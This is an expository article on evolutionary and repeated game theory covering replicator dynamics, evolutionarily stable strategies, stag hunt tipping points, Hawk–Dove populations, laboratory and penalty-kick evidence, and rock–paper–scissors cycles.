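# How Strategies Spread Among Competing Agents: Evolutionary and Repeated Games, from Hawk–Dove to the AI Race

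## Payoffs, populations and rules for changing strategy

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how the mix of strategies in a population changes as agents earn payoffs that depend on whom they meet and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. It grew out of ordinary game theory, the study of what fully rational players would choose, which goes back to papers by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1920s. In the early 1970s, John Maynard Smith and George Price dropped the assumption of rationality. In their version, an animal inherits its way of fighting, and its payoff is its number of offspring. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, also give the mathematics a cultural interpretation, in which a behaviour spreads because people copy whoever is doing better.

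Agents in these models need very little intelligence. Each one follows a discrete decision rule, which prescribes one definite action in each situation, and occasionally switches to another. Ordinary game theory, by contrast, often predicts that players will randomise in exact proportions. Whether a population of agents who never randomise ends up in those same proportions depends on the payoffs, how the agents revise their strategies, and which strategies are around to copy.

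### Payoffs and equilibria

A payoff matrix is a table of what each strategy earns against every strategy, including itself. With two strategies, A and B, the table has four numbers.

| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | a | b |
| B earns | c | d |

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miękisz, 2018), the police offer two suspects years off their sentences. A suspect who testifies while the other stays silent gets five years off, and the silent one gets none. Each gets one year off if both testify and three if both stay silent. Staying silent is cooperating and testifying is defecting, so a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1. A suspect gets more years off by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both stay silent than that both testify.

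A pure strategy is a definite action or rule for acting. In a mixed strategy, a single player randomises among actions with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may mix. At a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player uses must give that player the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player would use the better one more often. A player therefore loses nothing by mixing these actions in different proportions, which is one reason to doubt that real agents would keep to the exact probabilities.

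Maynard Smith and Price wanted a stricter test, one that takes account of what happens when a few newcomers try something different. Write E(X, Y) for what strategy X earns against strategy Y. Then S is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every other strategy T one of these conditions holds:

- T earns less against S than S earns against itself, that is, E(T, S) < E(S, S); or
- T does exactly as well against S as S itself does, but earns less against its own kind than S earns against T, that is, E(T, T) < E(S, T).

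When almost everyone plays S, a rare T-player meets S nearly every time, so the upper line usually determines whether T can spread. If the payoffs there tie, the outcome depends on the occasional meetings with other T-players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a simple example in which every pairing pays 1 except that strategy A earns 2 against itself. A population of B-players is at a Nash equilibrium, because a lone switcher to A still gets 1. But when two switchers meet they get 2 each, so A spreads and B is not an ESS. For a mixed equilibrium the tie is unavoidable, so stability depends on the lower line. The mixed equilibrium of Hawk–Dove, a contest over a resource, meets that condition, but the one in rock–paper–scissors does not.

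A population can play A half the time in two ways. Every member might toss a coin before each encounter, or half the members might always play A and the other half always B. The second is called a polymorphic population, meaning that different members play different pure strategies in stable proportions. Average payoffs are the same in both cases, because someone who meets a random member once has the same chance of facing A. But a coin-tosser who copies a neighbour changes nothing, while a member of a polymorphic population who copies someone playing the other strategy changes the shares. The standard equations describe polymorphic populations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they can be connected with the ESS by treating the probabilities in a mixed strategy as population shares, in which case the term is evolutionarily stable state.

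### How the shares change

Suppose a share x of a very large population plays A, and members meet at random. An A-player then earns π_A = ax + b(1 − x) on average, a B-player earns π_B = cx + d(1 − x), and the population average is π̄ = xπ_A + (1 − x)π_B.

Miękisz derives the equation of motion from a head count. In a short interval only a small fraction ε of the population plays, and each of those players leaves behind as many copies of itself as its payoff. If there were n_A players of A, there are now (1 − ε)n_A + εn_Aπ_A. The whole population has gone from n to (1 − ε)n + εnπ̄. Dividing the one by the other gives the new share of A, and subtracting the old share gives the change, εx(π_A − π̄)/(1 − ε + επ̄). Divide by ε, let ε shrink to zero, and what remains is the replicator equation:

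dx/dt = x(π_A − π̄)

A strategy's share of the population changes at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the strategy's payoff and the average payoff. With two strategies, A and B, this rate is x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B) for A, where x is A's share and π_A and π_B are the two payoffs.

If 60% of the population cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma above, a cooperator earns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and a defector earns 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 3.4. The average payoff is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 3.4 = 2.44, so the share of cooperators changes at the rate 0.6 × (1.8 − 2.44) = −0.384. After a tenth of a unit of time, that share has fallen from 60% to about 56%, and the average payoff has fallen from 2.44 to 2.37. Under this kind of selection, a strategy that earns more than the average can spread even if its spread lowers the average.

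Imitation can also produce the replicator equation, without births. Suppose each player occasionally picks another at random and, if the other earned more, adopts the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. A-players and B-players meet at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and the net flow between the strategies is also proportional to π_A − π_B, which gives the replicator equation, as Karl Schlag showed in 1998.

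Schlag's rule is one of many revision rules, which specify how an agent changes strategy. Players might instead copy any better earner, however small the gap, or choose the best reply to the current mix of strategies. Unlike imitation, best-replying can introduce a strategy that nobody is using. If everyone cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, imitators will cooperate for ever because there is no defector to copy, while players who choose the best reply will start defecting at once.

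When two strategies are both present, any rule that moves people towards the better earner pushes x in the same direction, so the choice of rule affects only the speed. With three or more, the rule can also affect where the population ends up. Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that the replicator equation eventually eliminates every strictly dominated strategy (one that always earns less than some particular alternative), provided all strategies are present at the start. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm found in 2011 that such strategies can survive under other rules, even when players compare their own payoff with what each other strategy would earn at that moment and switch only to better ones. Their example is rock–paper–scissors with a fourth option, a copy of paper that always earns slightly less than paper. From many starting mixes, the population cycles, with a fair number of players using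 the inferior copy.

### Two strategies: takeover, coexistence or a tipping point

For a two-strategy game it is possible to list everything the replicator equation can do, leaving aside ties. Setting π_A equal to π_B gives the one mix at which neither strategy has an advantage:

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d)

The formula matters only when the answer lies between 0 and 1.

| Payoffs | What happens |
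|---|---|
| a > c and b > d | A takes over from any starting mix |
| a < c and b < d | B takes over from any starting mix |
| a < c and b > d | A and B coexist, with a share x* playing A |
| a > c and b < d | All-A and all-B are both stable; A wins if its share starts above x* |

The prisoner's dilemma belongs to the row in which B takes over. In a coexistence game such as Hawk–Dove, each strategy does better when it is rare, so if A becomes too common, it earns less than B and its share shrinks. This correction depends on up-to-date information. In models that Miękisz reviews, players imitate each other based on payoffs from some time ago. The population still settles at x* if the delay is short, but a long delay makes it overshoot and keep oscillating around x*.

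Where both uniform populations are stable, x* is a tipping point. The standard example is the stag hunt, from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag worth 10 and share it. A hunter who deserts gets a hare worth 3, and the one left waiting gets nothing. With A as stag, a = 5, b = 0 and c = d = 3, so x* = 3/5. Everyone ends up hunting stag if more than 60% of the population does so at the start, and hunting hare if less than 60% does. The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting mixes that lead to it, and the all-hare outcome has the larger basin.

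The quantity x* is also the probability in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, in both stag hunts and coexistence games. In a coexistence game, a population of agents following fixed rules moves towards this equilibrium, which makes it a good forecast. In a stag hunt the population moves away from it, so x* is a threshold between two outcomes. Reporting only the mixed equilibrium therefore leaves out whether the population will settle there.

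When two strategies are both stable, the risk-dominant one does better against an even mix of the two. A is risk-dominant if a + b > c + d. This is equivalent to x* < 1/2, so the risk-dominant strategy always has the larger basin. It may not give the highest payoff when everyone adopts it, however. In the stag hunt, hare is risk-dominant because 3 + 3 > 5 + 0, but each player gets 5 when everyone hunts stag and only 3 when everyone hunts hare.

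### Finite populations

The replicator equation describes an infinite population, in which chance averages out. Traulsen and Hauert simulated finite populations playing a game in which strategy A always does better, starting with 20% of players using it and repeating the run 100,000 times. The runs stayed close together with 10,000 players but soon spread widely with 100. Many populations that economists study, such as the firms in one industry, are far smaller than that.

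Models of finite populations need a rule for single events. A popular one picks a player and a role model at random. The player then copies the role model with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

where the gap is the role model's payoff minus the player's own. Physicists know this curve as the Fermi function, and *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) used it to span the whole range from pure chance to strict imitation. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) still treats it as a common way to model evolution in a population. The number β is the selection intensity. At β = 0 every comparison is a coin toss. At β = 1 a player copies someone who earned one unit more with probability 0.73, and copies someone who earned one unit less with probability 0.27. At β = 5 the figures are 0.993 and 0.007. So imitators sometimes pick up worse strategies, and this turns out to matter a great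 deal.

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the payoffs. As *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out, multiplying all the payoffs by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by it, whereas adding a constant to every payoff has no effect. A β that gives weak selection in a game with payoffs in the thousands would therefore give almost no selection in a game with payoffs around one.

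The main alternative, the Moran process, comes from genetics. At each step, one individual is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member, so the population size N stays fixed. Fitness is usually 1 − β + βπ, a weighted average of a constant background fitness of 1 and the payoff π. The Moran and Fermi processes give the same results when β is small, but the Fermi process has simpler formulas when β is large.

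Without any source of new strategies, every finite population ends up uniform sooner or later. Biologists call this fixation. It happens even in coexistence games, although there the expected wait grows exponentially with N and a large population will in practice stay mixed. The natural thing to calculate is the chance ρ_A that a single A-player, dropped into a population of B-players, ends with A taking over. Let γ_j be the chance of losing an A-player in the next step divided by the chance of gaining one, when there are j of them. Then

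ρ_A = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1})

and under the Fermi rule γ_j is simply exp(−β(π_A − π_B)), with the payoffs worked out for j players of A. If the strategies earn the same, every γ_j is 1 and ρ_A is 1/N. That is the benchmark: selection helps a newcomer only if the newcomer's chance beats 1/N.

In a game with a tipping point x*, a lone A-player starts below it and can cross it only by luck. Under weak selection and in a large population, its chance of taking over still exceeds 1/N if x* is below one third. Traulsen and Hauert explain the fraction by noting that, during an invasion, the invaders have on average a third of their encounters with their own kind. When x* lies between one third and two thirds, neither strategy has a better than 1/N chance of taking over from a single player. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* also notes that a traditional ESS need not be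 stable in a finite population.

Mutation keeps such a population from ever settling, because every so often a player adopts a strategy at random, through error or experiment. The shares of time the population spends in each composition over the long run form its stationary distribution. This is easy to calculate if mutations are so rare that each mutant has either died out or taken over before the next one appears. The population then jumps between all-A and all-B, and spends a share ρ_A/(ρ_A + ρ_B) of its time at all-A. Under the Fermi rule, in a large population, ρ_A exceeds ρ_B exactly when A is risk-dominant, whatever the value of β.

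### Why rare errors favour the risk-dominant outcome

Two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* reached much the same conclusion about players who choose less randomly than Fermi imitators. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993), a finite population moves steadily towards whichever strategy is earning more, with occasional random switches. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players choose the best reply to incomplete information about past play, with occasional mistakes. In both models, as these random switches or mistakes become very rare, a population playing a two-strategy coordination game spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant outcome, which is therefore called stochastically stable.

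The reason is that it takes fewer mistakes to leave stag than to leave hare. Suppose ten players are in the stag hunt, and each plays everyone else in every period. If all are hunting hare, seven must switch to stag by mistake before stag pays better. If all are hunting stag, four mistakes are enough to make hare pay better. When each player errs with a small probability ε, seven errors have a probability of the order of ε⁷ and four of the order of ε⁴. As ε shrinks, seven errors become ever less likely relative to four, and in the limit the population is always hunting hare, even though everyone is poorer than if all hunted stag.

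The theorem is sound, but its long-run prediction may take a very long time to apply. If all ten players move to the better strategy each period and then err with probability 1 in 100, a population of stag hunters will last about 500,000 periods before it collapses, and a population of hare hunters more than 800 billion. Over any ordinary span of time, the population's starting point matters more than its long-run outcome. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) credits Glenn Ellison with raising this point in 1993, and adds that waits can be much shorter if the population can move between outcomes in small steps. It also cites a 1996 result by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that if error rates may differ from one state to another, any stable outcome can be selected with a suitable choice of rates.

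A smaller change to the model also reverses the result. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo let each player meet only one opponent per period before comparing payoffs. Two players who try stag by mistake may then meet each other and earn 5 each while everyone else earns 3, so others copy them. With ten players, escaping from hare now takes two errors and escaping from stag takes three, so the efficient outcome is the stochastically stable one. Miękisz found, however, that at a fixed error rate the risk-dominant strategy regains the majority if the population is large enough. The 1993 results provide a default for populations in which payoffs average over many encounters and errors are equally likely everywhere.

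### Repetition turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

So far, we have treated each encounter separately. If the same two players may meet again, they can respond to what has already happened, and a strategy becomes a rule for the whole relationship. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that the game goes on for another round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is 4 when δ = 0.75.

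With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average. Each player uses either "always defect" or "cooperate until betrayed", which means cooperating until the other player defects and defecting from then on. Two conditional cooperators earn 3 per round, for an expected total of 12 each. When a conditional cooperator meets a constant defector, the cooperator earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the three expected rounds after it, for a total of 3, while the defector earns 5 + 3 = 8. Two constant defectors earn 4 each.

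| | Against "cooperate until betrayed" | Against "always defect" |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooperate until betrayed" earns | 12 | 3 |
| "Always defect" earns | 8 | 4 |

Defecting still earns more in every round, but neither rule dominates the other over the whole repeated game. Against a conditional cooperator, conditional cooperation earns 12 and constant defection earns 8. Against a constant defector, they earn 3 and 4. This is the pattern of a stag hunt, with a tipping point at x* = (4 − 3)/(12 − 3 − 8 + 4) = 1/5, so constant defection wins only if fewer than 20% of the population cooperate conditionally. Conditional cooperation is also risk-dominant, because its two payoffs sum to 15 and those of constant defection sum to 12. Tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, would earn the same payoffs as conditional cooperation here.

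In a small population, either strategy can take over by chance, but conditional cooperators are more likely to do so. With ten players who imitate by the Fermi rule at β = 0.1, a lone conditional cooperator takes over a population of defectors with probability 9.8%, slightly under the neutral 10%. A lone defector takes over a population of conditional cooperators with probability 4.9%. The first takeover is twice as likely as the second, so if mutations are rare, the population spends two thirds of its time cooperating. At β = 1 both takeovers are less likely, at 2.1% and 0.002%, but the ratio between them is much larger, so the population cooperates 99.9% of the time.

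These results depend on δ. For the same stage payoffs, the tipping point is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), which is 6% when δ = 0.9 and 50% when δ = 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, a population of conditional cooperators can still resist a few defectors, but defection is risk-dominant and has the larger basin of attraction, so rare errors will tend to shift the population to defection. At δ = 0.5 or below, conditional cooperation is no longer stable, and the repeated game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

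These results depend equally on there being only two strategies. Suppose that some players cooperate unconditionally. Conditional cooperators never defect first, so unconditional cooperators also earn 12, both against them and against each other. Because these payoffs are tied, conditional cooperation fails both conditions for an ESS, and the payoffs don't stop unconditional cooperators from becoming common enough for a defector to exploit.

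## Hawk–Dove: one player who randomises or a population that divides

Hawk–Dove is a contest between two animals that want the same thing, such as a territory. It grew out of Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper on why animals with dangerous weapons so often settle disputes by display. A Hawk escalates until its rival retreats or one of them is injured. A Dove only displays, and retreats if its rival escalates.

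The prize is worth V, and an injury lowers a player's payoff by C. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize, and two Doves share it. The table gives the payoffs for V = 12 and C = 18.

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 12 |
| Dove earns | 0 | V/2 = 6 |

If a share x of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk gets 12 − 15x on average and a Dove gets 6 − 6x. These are equal when x = 2/3. In general, Hawk's advantage over Dove is ½(V − Cx), where V is the value of the prize and C is the loss from an injury, so the equilibrium share of Hawks is V/C. If V is greater than C, Hawks always do better than Doves and everyone becomes a Hawk.

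When two thirds of the population are Hawks, everyone earns 2 on average, whereas a population of Doves would earn 6 each. The loss comes entirely from fights between Hawks. Surprisingly, more dangerous weapons make the population better off. If C doubles to 36, the share of Hawks falls to a third and average earnings rise to 4.

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) shows that escalating with probability V/C is an ESS. Against a mutant that escalates with a different probability q, this strategy earns ½C(V/C − q)² more than the mutant earns against its own kind.

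The result holds only for the strategies in the table and mixtures of them. The 1973 paper also considered animals that respond to their rival's behaviour during a contest, and concluded that the ESS was to display but fight back if attacked. As Maynard Smith and Parker recount, J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves later found a second stable outcome in the same model, a mixture of Hawks and "Bullies", who escalate but retreat if their rival fights back. Which one evolves depends on how the ancestral population behaved.

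### Two populations with the same average

A Hawk share of two thirds could mean that every animal escalates two thirds of the time, or that two thirds of the animals always escalate and the rest never do. Either way, in one large, randomly matched population, four ninths of contests are between two Hawks, four ninths between a Hawk and a Dove, and one ninth between two Doves. A constant Hawk, a constant Dove and a randomiser would each earn 2 on average in either population, so selection doesn't favour any of them.

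Their risks differ, however. A constant Hawk gets 12 two thirds of the time and −18 the rest of the time. A constant Dove gets 6 a third of the time and otherwise nothing. Suppose an animal has one contest and needs at least 5 to survive. Two thirds of the Hawks survive but only a third of the Doves. If anything above −5 is enough, every Dove survives and a third of the Hawks die. Either threshold would move the share of Hawks in a divided population away from V/C, whereas the survivors of a population of randomisers would go on behaving as before.

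*Worst-case control via linear programming* (2024) covers a version in which each animal meets every other and survives if its average payoff exceeds a threshold. A threshold well above the mean favours the strategy with more variable payoffs. But the spread of these averages shrinks with the square root of the population size, so variance has little effect in a large population.

Chance can also shift the shares of Hawks and Doves, which tends to help randomisers. Suppose bad luck among the Doves raises the share of Hawks in a divided population from 67% to 70%. Hawks now earn 1.5 and Doves 1.8, for an average of 1.59, while a lone randomiser who still escalates two thirds of the time earns 1.60. If the share of Hawks falls to 60% instead, the average is 2.76 and the randomiser earns 2.80. The randomiser beats the average whether the share of Hawks rises or falls. Martins and Vicente (2007),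 in *The Effect of a Random Drift on Mixed and Pure Strategies*, conclude that with any amount of noise in reproduction, randomisers will eventually drive out both pure types in any coexistence game.

That conclusion is too strong for finite populations. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, simulated a finite population playing Hawk–Dove and found that randomisers were likely to take over, but never certain to, however large the population. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, explain why. Many combinations of Hawks, Doves and randomisers have the same overall rate of escalation, and the population drifts among them by chance until either the randomisers or the pure types die out. Randomisers have an advantage that biases this drift, but in a larger population the advantage and the effect of chance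 weaken in the same proportion, so the process takes longer but the odds stay the same. If V/C is one half and the three types start out equally common, the probability that randomisers take over is a little over half.

With only these three types, rare mutations should still favour randomisers in the long run, because a single randomiser can take over a divided population far more easily than a few pure types can take over a population of randomisers. But Nunn and colleagues also allow intermediate types, which escalate with other probabilities. Once constant Hawks are present, the rest of the population gains little by moving closer to V/C, so a division can last a long time. In simulations, Orzack and Hines (2005, *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*) likewise found that a uniform population of randomisers evolves much less often than earlier work had reported, and that the odds depend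 on which strategies are present at the start.

A divided population can also lose one of its types. In the simulations in *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, the share of Hawks matched the theory until V/C rose above 0.9. The few remaining Doves then died out by chance, and the Hawks went extinct because they lost on average from fighting each other.

### When contestants can tell two sides apart

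Suppose instead that the players form two groups and each player meets only members of the other group. A player's best strategy then depends on the share of Hawks in the other group. If both groups start at two thirds Hawk and a few Doves in the second group switch to Hawk, members of the first group do better as Doves. As they switch to Dove, playing Hawk becomes more rewarding for the second group, so more of its members do it. The second group ends up all Hawk and the first all Dove, because members of the same group never meet. In a single population, the extra Hawks would meet each other and their share would fall back to two thirds.

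This happens from almost any starting point, under any rule that moves players towards the strategy that earns more. The rule can affect which group becomes the Hawks. Under the replicator equation, it is the group that starts with more Hawks. Other rules guarantee this only if the share of Hawks starts above V/C in one group and below it in the other.

A single population can split in the same way if contestants have different roles. Suppose everyone fights when they own the territory and yields when they are the intruder. With V = 12 and C = 18, someone who is the owner in half of their contests earns 6 on average, and nobody gets hurt. In this population, a constant Hawk would earn 12 as owner and −3 as intruder, an average of 4.5. A randomiser would average 4 and a constant Dove 3.

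The ownership rule can also invade a population of randomisers. The first few animals to follow it earn 2 against randomisers, the same as randomisers earn against each other. But when two rule-followers meet, they earn an average of 6 each, while a randomiser who meets a rule-follower averages only 4. So escalating with probability V/C is no longer an ESS once animals can respond to ownership. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, add that the rule is stable only if a fight would do enough damage. Here that means C must exceed V, since otherwise intruders would do better to fight.

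The opposite rule, by which intruders fight and owners yield, is just as stable if the roles make no other difference. Usually the roles do matter in other ways, for instance because the owner knows the territory and would lose more by leaving it. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed this case for a contest won by whoever waits longer. Both rules could still be stable, but a population that began by ignoring the difference between the roles would evolve towards the rule that favours the owner.

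Selten (1978), in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts*, proved that an ESS cannot involve randomising if the two contestants always have different roles, such as owner and intruder. Geritz (2011) derives the same result in lecture notes. Suppose that owners in a stable population did randomise. Fighting and yielding would then have to give them the same expected payoff. A mutant that always fought as owner, but behaved normally as intruder, would therefore do as well against the existing population as everyone else does. It would also do as well as they do against other mutants, because owners only meet intruders, and mutant intruders behave normally. The randomising strategy is therefore not an ESS, because an ESS must do better than the mutant in at least one of these comparisons.

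### Hawk–Dove in the laboratory

In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested these predictions on students, using V = 12 and C = 18 and adding 3 to every payoff. Seven sessions had 12 students and one had 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods, in which students could switch between Hawk and Dove at any moment and continuously earned the average payoff against all their current opponents. Students played against everyone else in their session for half the periods, and for the other half they were in two groups and played only against members of the other group. They didn't know which arrangement applied, and the screen looked the same in both.

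| | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of Hawks | 67% | 50% |
| Observed share of Hawks | Close to 67% within seconds | Rose to at least 67%, then fell about halfway to 50% |
| Predicted gap between the more and less hawkish groups | 21 points, from chance alone | 100 points |
| Observed gap at the end of a period | 23 points | 60 points |
| Predicted earnings, as a share of the maximum | 56% | 100% |
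| Observed earnings at the end of a period | 55% | 77% |

The prediction for one population was very accurate. With two populations, the groups clearly moved apart, even though full separation would give one side 15 and the other 3. They were still separating when the two minutes ended, so they may have needed more time.

The outcome of one period also affected the next. The computer gave each student a random strategy at the start of every period. If these strategies put the two groups on the same sides of V/C as at the end of the previous period, the groups finished on those sides about 90% of the time. If the strategies reversed the groups' positions, the two groups were about equally likely to end up as the Hawks.

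A population can match the mixed equilibrium without its members randomising, and this seems to have happened in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, where many students played mostly Hawk or mostly Dove. In the one-population periods, only about 60% of students were using the higher-earning strategy at any given moment, but the two strategies earned almost the same, so the other students had little reason to switch.

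### Private reasons for definite choices

In 1973, the economist John Harsanyi showed how players making definite choices can produce the proportions of a mixed equilibrium, an idea economists call purification. Suppose each player gets a small private bonus from fighting, equally likely to be anything between −0.5 and 0.5, and rivals can't see it. If 65% of players fight, the payoff from fighting is 6 − 9 × 0.65 = 0.15 higher than from yielding, before the bonus. Everyone whose bonus is above −0.15 should therefore fight, and that is exactly 65% of players. No player randomises, and almost everyone has a strict preference, but a rival who can't see the bonus faces a 65% chance of a fight. If the bonuses range only from −0.05 to 0.05, the share who fight is 66.5%, and it approaches two thirds as the range shrinks to zero.

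Purification is compatible with both readings of V/C. If the bonus changes from one contest to the next, perhaps with hunger, the same animal sometimes fights and sometimes yields, and so appears to randomise. If the bonus reflects a lasting temperament, the population divides into Hawks and Doves. *Hawks, doves, and mixed-symmetry games* contains a related model in which each animal knows its own size but not its rival's, so large animals fight and small ones don't.

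Harsanyi's argument answers the objection from the previous section that players at a mixed equilibrium have no reason to keep to the exact probabilities, but it doesn't make the equilibrium stable. If everyone in the two separate groups gets a bonus between −0.5 and 0.5, it is still an equilibrium for 65% of each group to fight. But if the share of Hawks in one group rises by a single percentage point, the payoff from fighting falls by 0.09 for members of the other group, and 9% of them switch to Dove. The first group then responds even more strongly, and the two groups separate as before. The argument also applies to the mixed equilibrium of a stag hunt, which is a tipping point where no population would stay.

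Private information also does not settle which equilibrium players will reach. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) studied the waiting contest with private information in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* and found a continuum of equilibria in which the two sides behave differently. The argument also depends on the bonuses staying private. If the same players meet repeatedly, they can learn who usually fights and respond to that opponent rather than to the population average.

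### Sorting into entrants and stayers-out

Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, studied this kind of repeated encounter in an experiment where six students chose independently in each round whether to enter a market. Staying out always paid $8. Entering paid $10.20 to a sole entrant, $8.20 each to two, $6.20 each to three, and $2 less each for every additional entrant. Students were paid for four rounds drawn at random.

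The game has an equilibrium in which everyone enters with probability 0.22, and others in which two particular players always enter and four never do. Duffy and Hopkins proved that two standard models of learning lead to the second kind. In one model, players repeat choices that have given them high payoffs, and in the other they also consider the payoff the alternative would have given. In both models, if one player happens to enter a little more often than the rest, entry becomes less attractive to the others. They then enter less often, which makes entry more attractive to the first player. The same process separates two populations in Hawk–Dove, except that here each player is effectively a population of one.

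There were nine sessions of 100 rounds, three under each of three conditions. Some students saw only their own payoffs, some also knew the payoff rule and how many players had entered, and those with full information could also see what each other player had done. In two of the three full-information sessions, the group sorted perfectly, with the same two players entering every round from round 54 to the end in one session and from round 85 in the other. The third group sorted perfectly for only seven rounds. In the other two conditions, groups had moved towards sorting by the end but hadn't completed it.

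Sorting could be expensive. In the session that settled by round 54, three players competed for the two places, and over one stretch of ten rounds their payoffs averaged $6.20, when staying out would have paid $8. One of them eventually gave up, and the two who remained earned 20 cents a round more than they would have by staying out.

Showing individual choices had an effect that neither learning model predicts, which is a problem for the theory. A plausible explanation is that players who can see who keeps entering can give way to those people. It would have been much harder to tell from the number of entrants alone whether players had sorted. Over the last 50 rounds, the sessions averaged between 1.5 and 2.4 entrants, compared with 1.3 if everyone randomised and 2 if they sorted. Earlier experiments had also found averages close to equilibrium, although individual behaviour fitted no equilibrium,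 but many were shorter or kept changing the size of the market.

### Penalty kicks

In Hawk–Dove and market entry, players benefit from being predictable, because rivals will yield to someone they expect to fight and stay out of a market they expect someone else to enter. In football, a penalty taker who always shoots to the same side makes it easy for the goalkeeper to choose where to dive. Professionals also face opponents who may have studied their previous kicks, so individual randomising should be easiest to find in their penalties.

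The economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta analysed 1,417 penalties from professional matches in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003). Each kicker has a natural side, which is easier to hit with their stronger foot. Scoring rates depended on both the kicker's and the goalkeeper's choices.

| | Goalkeeper dives to the natural side | Goalkeeper dives to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the natural side | 70% scored | 93% scored |
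| Kick to the other side | 95% scored | 58% scored |

In the mixed equilibrium calculated from these rates, kickers choose their natural side 61% of the time and goalkeepers dive that way 58% of the time. The actual figures were 60% and 58%.

These totals could come from a divided population, in which some kickers always shoot one way and others always shoot the other way. So Palacios-Huerta also looked at 42 individual kickers and goalkeepers with at least 30 penalties each. For nearly all of them, success rates on the two sides did not differ significantly, and past choices didn't help predict the next one. This is good evidence that individuals randomise, though a few dozen penalties per player are too few to rule out mild habits.

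In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Mark Walker and John Wooders found that professional tennis players won about equally often when serving to the left and to the right, as the theory requires, but switched sides too often for their choices to be random.

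## Rock–paper–scissors: populations that never settle

A predictable player loses at rock–paper–scissors, and the game's only Nash equilibrium is to play each action at random a third of the time. But when each member of a population plays one action and sometimes switches to that of a better earner, the shares playing each action tend to cycle. If rock is common, paper earns more and spreads. Scissors then spreads by beating paper, and eventually rock becomes common again. Biologists have found male lizards whose three mating strategies beat one another in this way, and economists apply the same idea to firms whose prices keep changing.

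Suppose that the payoff is a for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss, where a is greater than 1.

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock earns | 1 | 0 | a |
| Paper earns | a | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors earns | 0 | a | 1 |

### Spiralling in, circling and spiralling out

Let x, y and z be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Rock earns x + az on average, paper earns y + ax and scissors earns z + ay. Under the replicator equation, each share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. The product xyz grows at the sum of these three rates, which comes to

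(a − 2)(1 − 3(xy + yz + zx))

The second bracket is zero when the shares are equal and positive otherwise, so only a − 2 affects the sign. The product is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal, and falls to zero as any strategy dies out. If a is greater than 2, the product keeps rising and the population spirals in to equal shares. If a equals 2, the product never changes and the population follows the same closed loop forever. If a is less than 2, the product falls and the population spirals outwards until nearly everyone plays rock, then nearly everyone plays paper, then scissors, with each phase lasting longer than the one before.

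The test for an ESS has the same threshold. A few mutants who always play rock earn 1 against each other, while the equilibrium mixture earns (1 + a)/3 against them. The mixture does better if a exceeds 2. With the usual payoffs, a = 2, both earn the same, so the mixture is not an ESS.

Cycling also changes what people earn. The two players earn a total of *a* when one of them wins and 2 when they tie. Ties are more frequent when one action is much more common than the others, as happens during a cycle, so cycles raise the average payoff if *a* is below 2 and lower it if *a* is above 2.

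### Updating in rounds

The replicator equation assumes that shares change continuously. Suppose instead that the whole population updates at once, with each share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff. When a = 2 the average is always 1, so a single step looks like this:

| | Share now | Payoff | Next share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Paper | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.39 |
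| Scissors | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The product of the shares has fallen from 0.0300 to 0.0281, so the population is no longer on the loop where it started. The product falls at every step because each step multiplies it by the three payoffs. These always add up to 3, and three positive numbers that add up to 3 have a product below 1 unless they are all equal. The loop curves but each step is straight, so the population lands outside the loop.

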